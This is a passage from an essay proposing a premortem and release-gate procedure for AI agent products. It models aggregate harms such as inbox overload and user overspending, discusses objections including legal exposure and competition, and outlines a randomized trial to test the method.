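| Users of agents | Users who overspend each month | Messages per recipient each day | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 6 | 0 |
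| 100 million | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |

During the pilot, a recipient gets about one message a month and probably answers it, so the pilot would show a high reply rate and satisfied users. Even 10 million users cause no problem in this model. At 100 million users, recipients miss two-thirds of the messages, possibly including a real customer's enquiry.

A single message from an AI agent can be reasonable. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email sent in September 2026 by an agent called Christopher, which disclosed that it was an AI, offered a specific criticism of a publishing tool and ended by accepting "no" as a complete answer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards for Dots that include custom rules and a separate check before an agent acts. Checking each action could stop a bad purchase, but it would probably not stop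 Christopher's email, even if agents sent ten million like it.

A company can get an earlier warning by watching the people most exposed. If journalists receive ten times as many messages as the average recipient, they reach their limit of 20 a day when agents have 3.3 million users, rather than 33 million. Some people with public addresses already report similar overload. *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email* (Voorhees) describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated pitches in 2026, and *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too* (Heer, 2026) quotes another writer whose spam filters can no longer keep up. Many of those emails may come from ordinary marketing software, so these reports are more useful as a warning about personal agents than as a measure of their effects.

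The company could test restaurant bookings by releasing the agent to nearly everyone in one town, as suggested earlier, and asking the local restaurants how they were coping. It could test email among colleagues in a single workplace. OpenAI has already made Dots available by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so it could compare how many messages employees leave unread before and after a whole firm starts using agents. Neither test would cover email from strangers outside the town or firm.

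Employees are convenient testers, but they see only their own side. When Meta tested Muse's phone calls on half its staff, some of them warned about sensitive information, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls*. A test like this misses complaints from the people who receive the calls, such as a restaurant owner who gets ten of them during lunch and can't post on the company's internal message board.

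A staged release also works only if the company can still reverse it. Users had become attached to GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it, and people might similarly build their working day around an agent. Lowering a message limit is easier than withdrawing the agent, so the company should include such limits from the start.

### Objections

A company could misuse the method by holding the session after it has decided to release, then citing the list as proof of its diligence. Klein and two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* describes the paper as a detailed look at how to run premortems properly.

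The company can make it harder to run the exercise just for show by holding it before announcing a launch date and writing down in advance which results would change the plan. It should also count how often the gate stops a launch. If each launch had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of 15 in a row passing would be about 4%. If 15 in a row do pass, the gate is probably too lenient or staff have learned which numbers to report.

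Competition may lead a company to override even a release gate that works, though companies in a race do sometimes wait. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after delaying another product, the model GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But the concerns that can delay a release may not include harms of success. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the heading for external deployment refers to "misuse and misalignment at scale", which doesn't cover a flood of polite emails. The exercise has a better chance of influencing a competitive company if it leads to inexpensive remedies. For example, limiting how many strangers an agent can email costs much less than a three-month delay.

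A long list of harms also makes false alarms more likely. If a company gates its release on 20 harms, and each warning sign has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 88%. With three harms, it is 27%. The company could therefore gate the release on the few harms that are both serious and reasonably likely, and only monitor the rest.

Even a correct alarm doesn't always justify delaying a release. If the agent would save each of 10 million users an hour a month, they lose 10 million hours in a month's delay. The delay prevents 1,000 people from overspending that month, so it is worthwhile only if each case is at least as bad as losing 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. A much smaller harm per case would justify the delay if the team used it to add a spending limit, because the limit would also prevent cases in every later month.

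Lawyers may object to having any list of predicted harms. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safeguards and marketing materials as well as security incidents. A regulator that had both the marketing materials and the list could compare an advertisement saying that the agent saves people money with a prediction that some users will overspend.

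This is a real drawback, and it could weaken the exercise, because people who expect a prosecutor to read their answers will write blander ones. Unsigned answers would help a little. But a company without a list isn't necessarily safer, since its employees will discuss the same worries in emails and chats that investigators can also demand. The list is most damaging if the company ignored it or told the public the opposite. A record showing that the company foresaw overspending, set a limit and checked the results might help its defence, depending on the law and the court.

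Regulators could reduce the problem by being lenient with labs that list potential harms honestly. Under a similar scheme in US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty.

Finally, some harms are beyond one lab's control. If a company runs a fifth of all agents and the gate halves the number of messages its agents send, the recipients in the table still get 54 a day instead of 60, so the company would have given something up and barely reduced the harm.

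For such harms, the exercise is most useful for showing whom the company needs to talk to. Restaurant booking offers a precedent. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book tables, according to *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026). Faisal reports that the booking platform Resy has banned bots. Agent companies could similarly agree to label automated messages so that recipients can sort them.

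Not every shared rule would work. Heer wishes email had come with nominal digital postage. At one cent a message, a spammer sending a million advertisements would pay $10,000, but the user of an agent that sends three messages a day would pay about 90 cents a month. The fee would deter spammers but hardly affect a flood of messages from 100 million ordinary people.

### A trial of the procedure

Several AI companies could test whether the procedure works by randomly assigning their release teams to two groups. One group would follow all seven steps. The other would spend the same time on the company's usual risk review and also answer a plain question about what harm wide adoption could do. Before assigning teams, the organisers should match them by how many users they expect, because a feature for 100 million people has more opportunity to do harm than one for 10,000. Each team would use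 the same method for all its launches during the trial.

Every team would deposit its list of predicted harms and their probabilities with an outside body before release. Twelve months after each launch, assessors who didn't know which method the team had used would look for harms in complaints, usage records and surveys, including surveys of people who deal with the product's users. They would record how each harm happened, so that a team couldn't get credit for a lucky guess. They would then compare the harms with the lists, count the false alarms and calculate Brier scores.

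The trial would have to be large. Suppose teams using the usual review foresee the main harm in 40% of harmful launches, and teams using the procedure foresee it in 70%. The organisers would need about 40 harmful launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at 5% significance). If three launches in ten do harm, they would need about 130 launches per group. To show that the procedure cuts the share of harmful launches from 30% to 20%, they would need about 290 per group. They would need still more if launches by the same team tend to have similar outcomes. No company has that many major releases, but large companies change features constantly, and several companies together could probably reach 130 launches per group.

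A team that foresees a harm and prevents it will seem to have raised a false alarm. The organisers could ask teams to forecast what would happen if they released the product exactly as planned, then exclude from the accuracy scores any harm that a team took steps to prevent. Any benefit from prevention would still show up as fewer harmful launches in that team's group.

Aggregate harms would make even this comparison less clear. If agents from both groups write to the same inboxes, the flood of messages will look equally bad for both groups, even if one was more careful. The trial could still show which teams had foreseen the flood. For local harms, such as those to restaurants, the companies could apply the safeguards in a randomly chosen half of the cities.

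Some of the harms on the lists would also take longer than twelve months to appear. The outside body could keep the lists and have assessors score them again after five years, which would cost little compared with the original trial.
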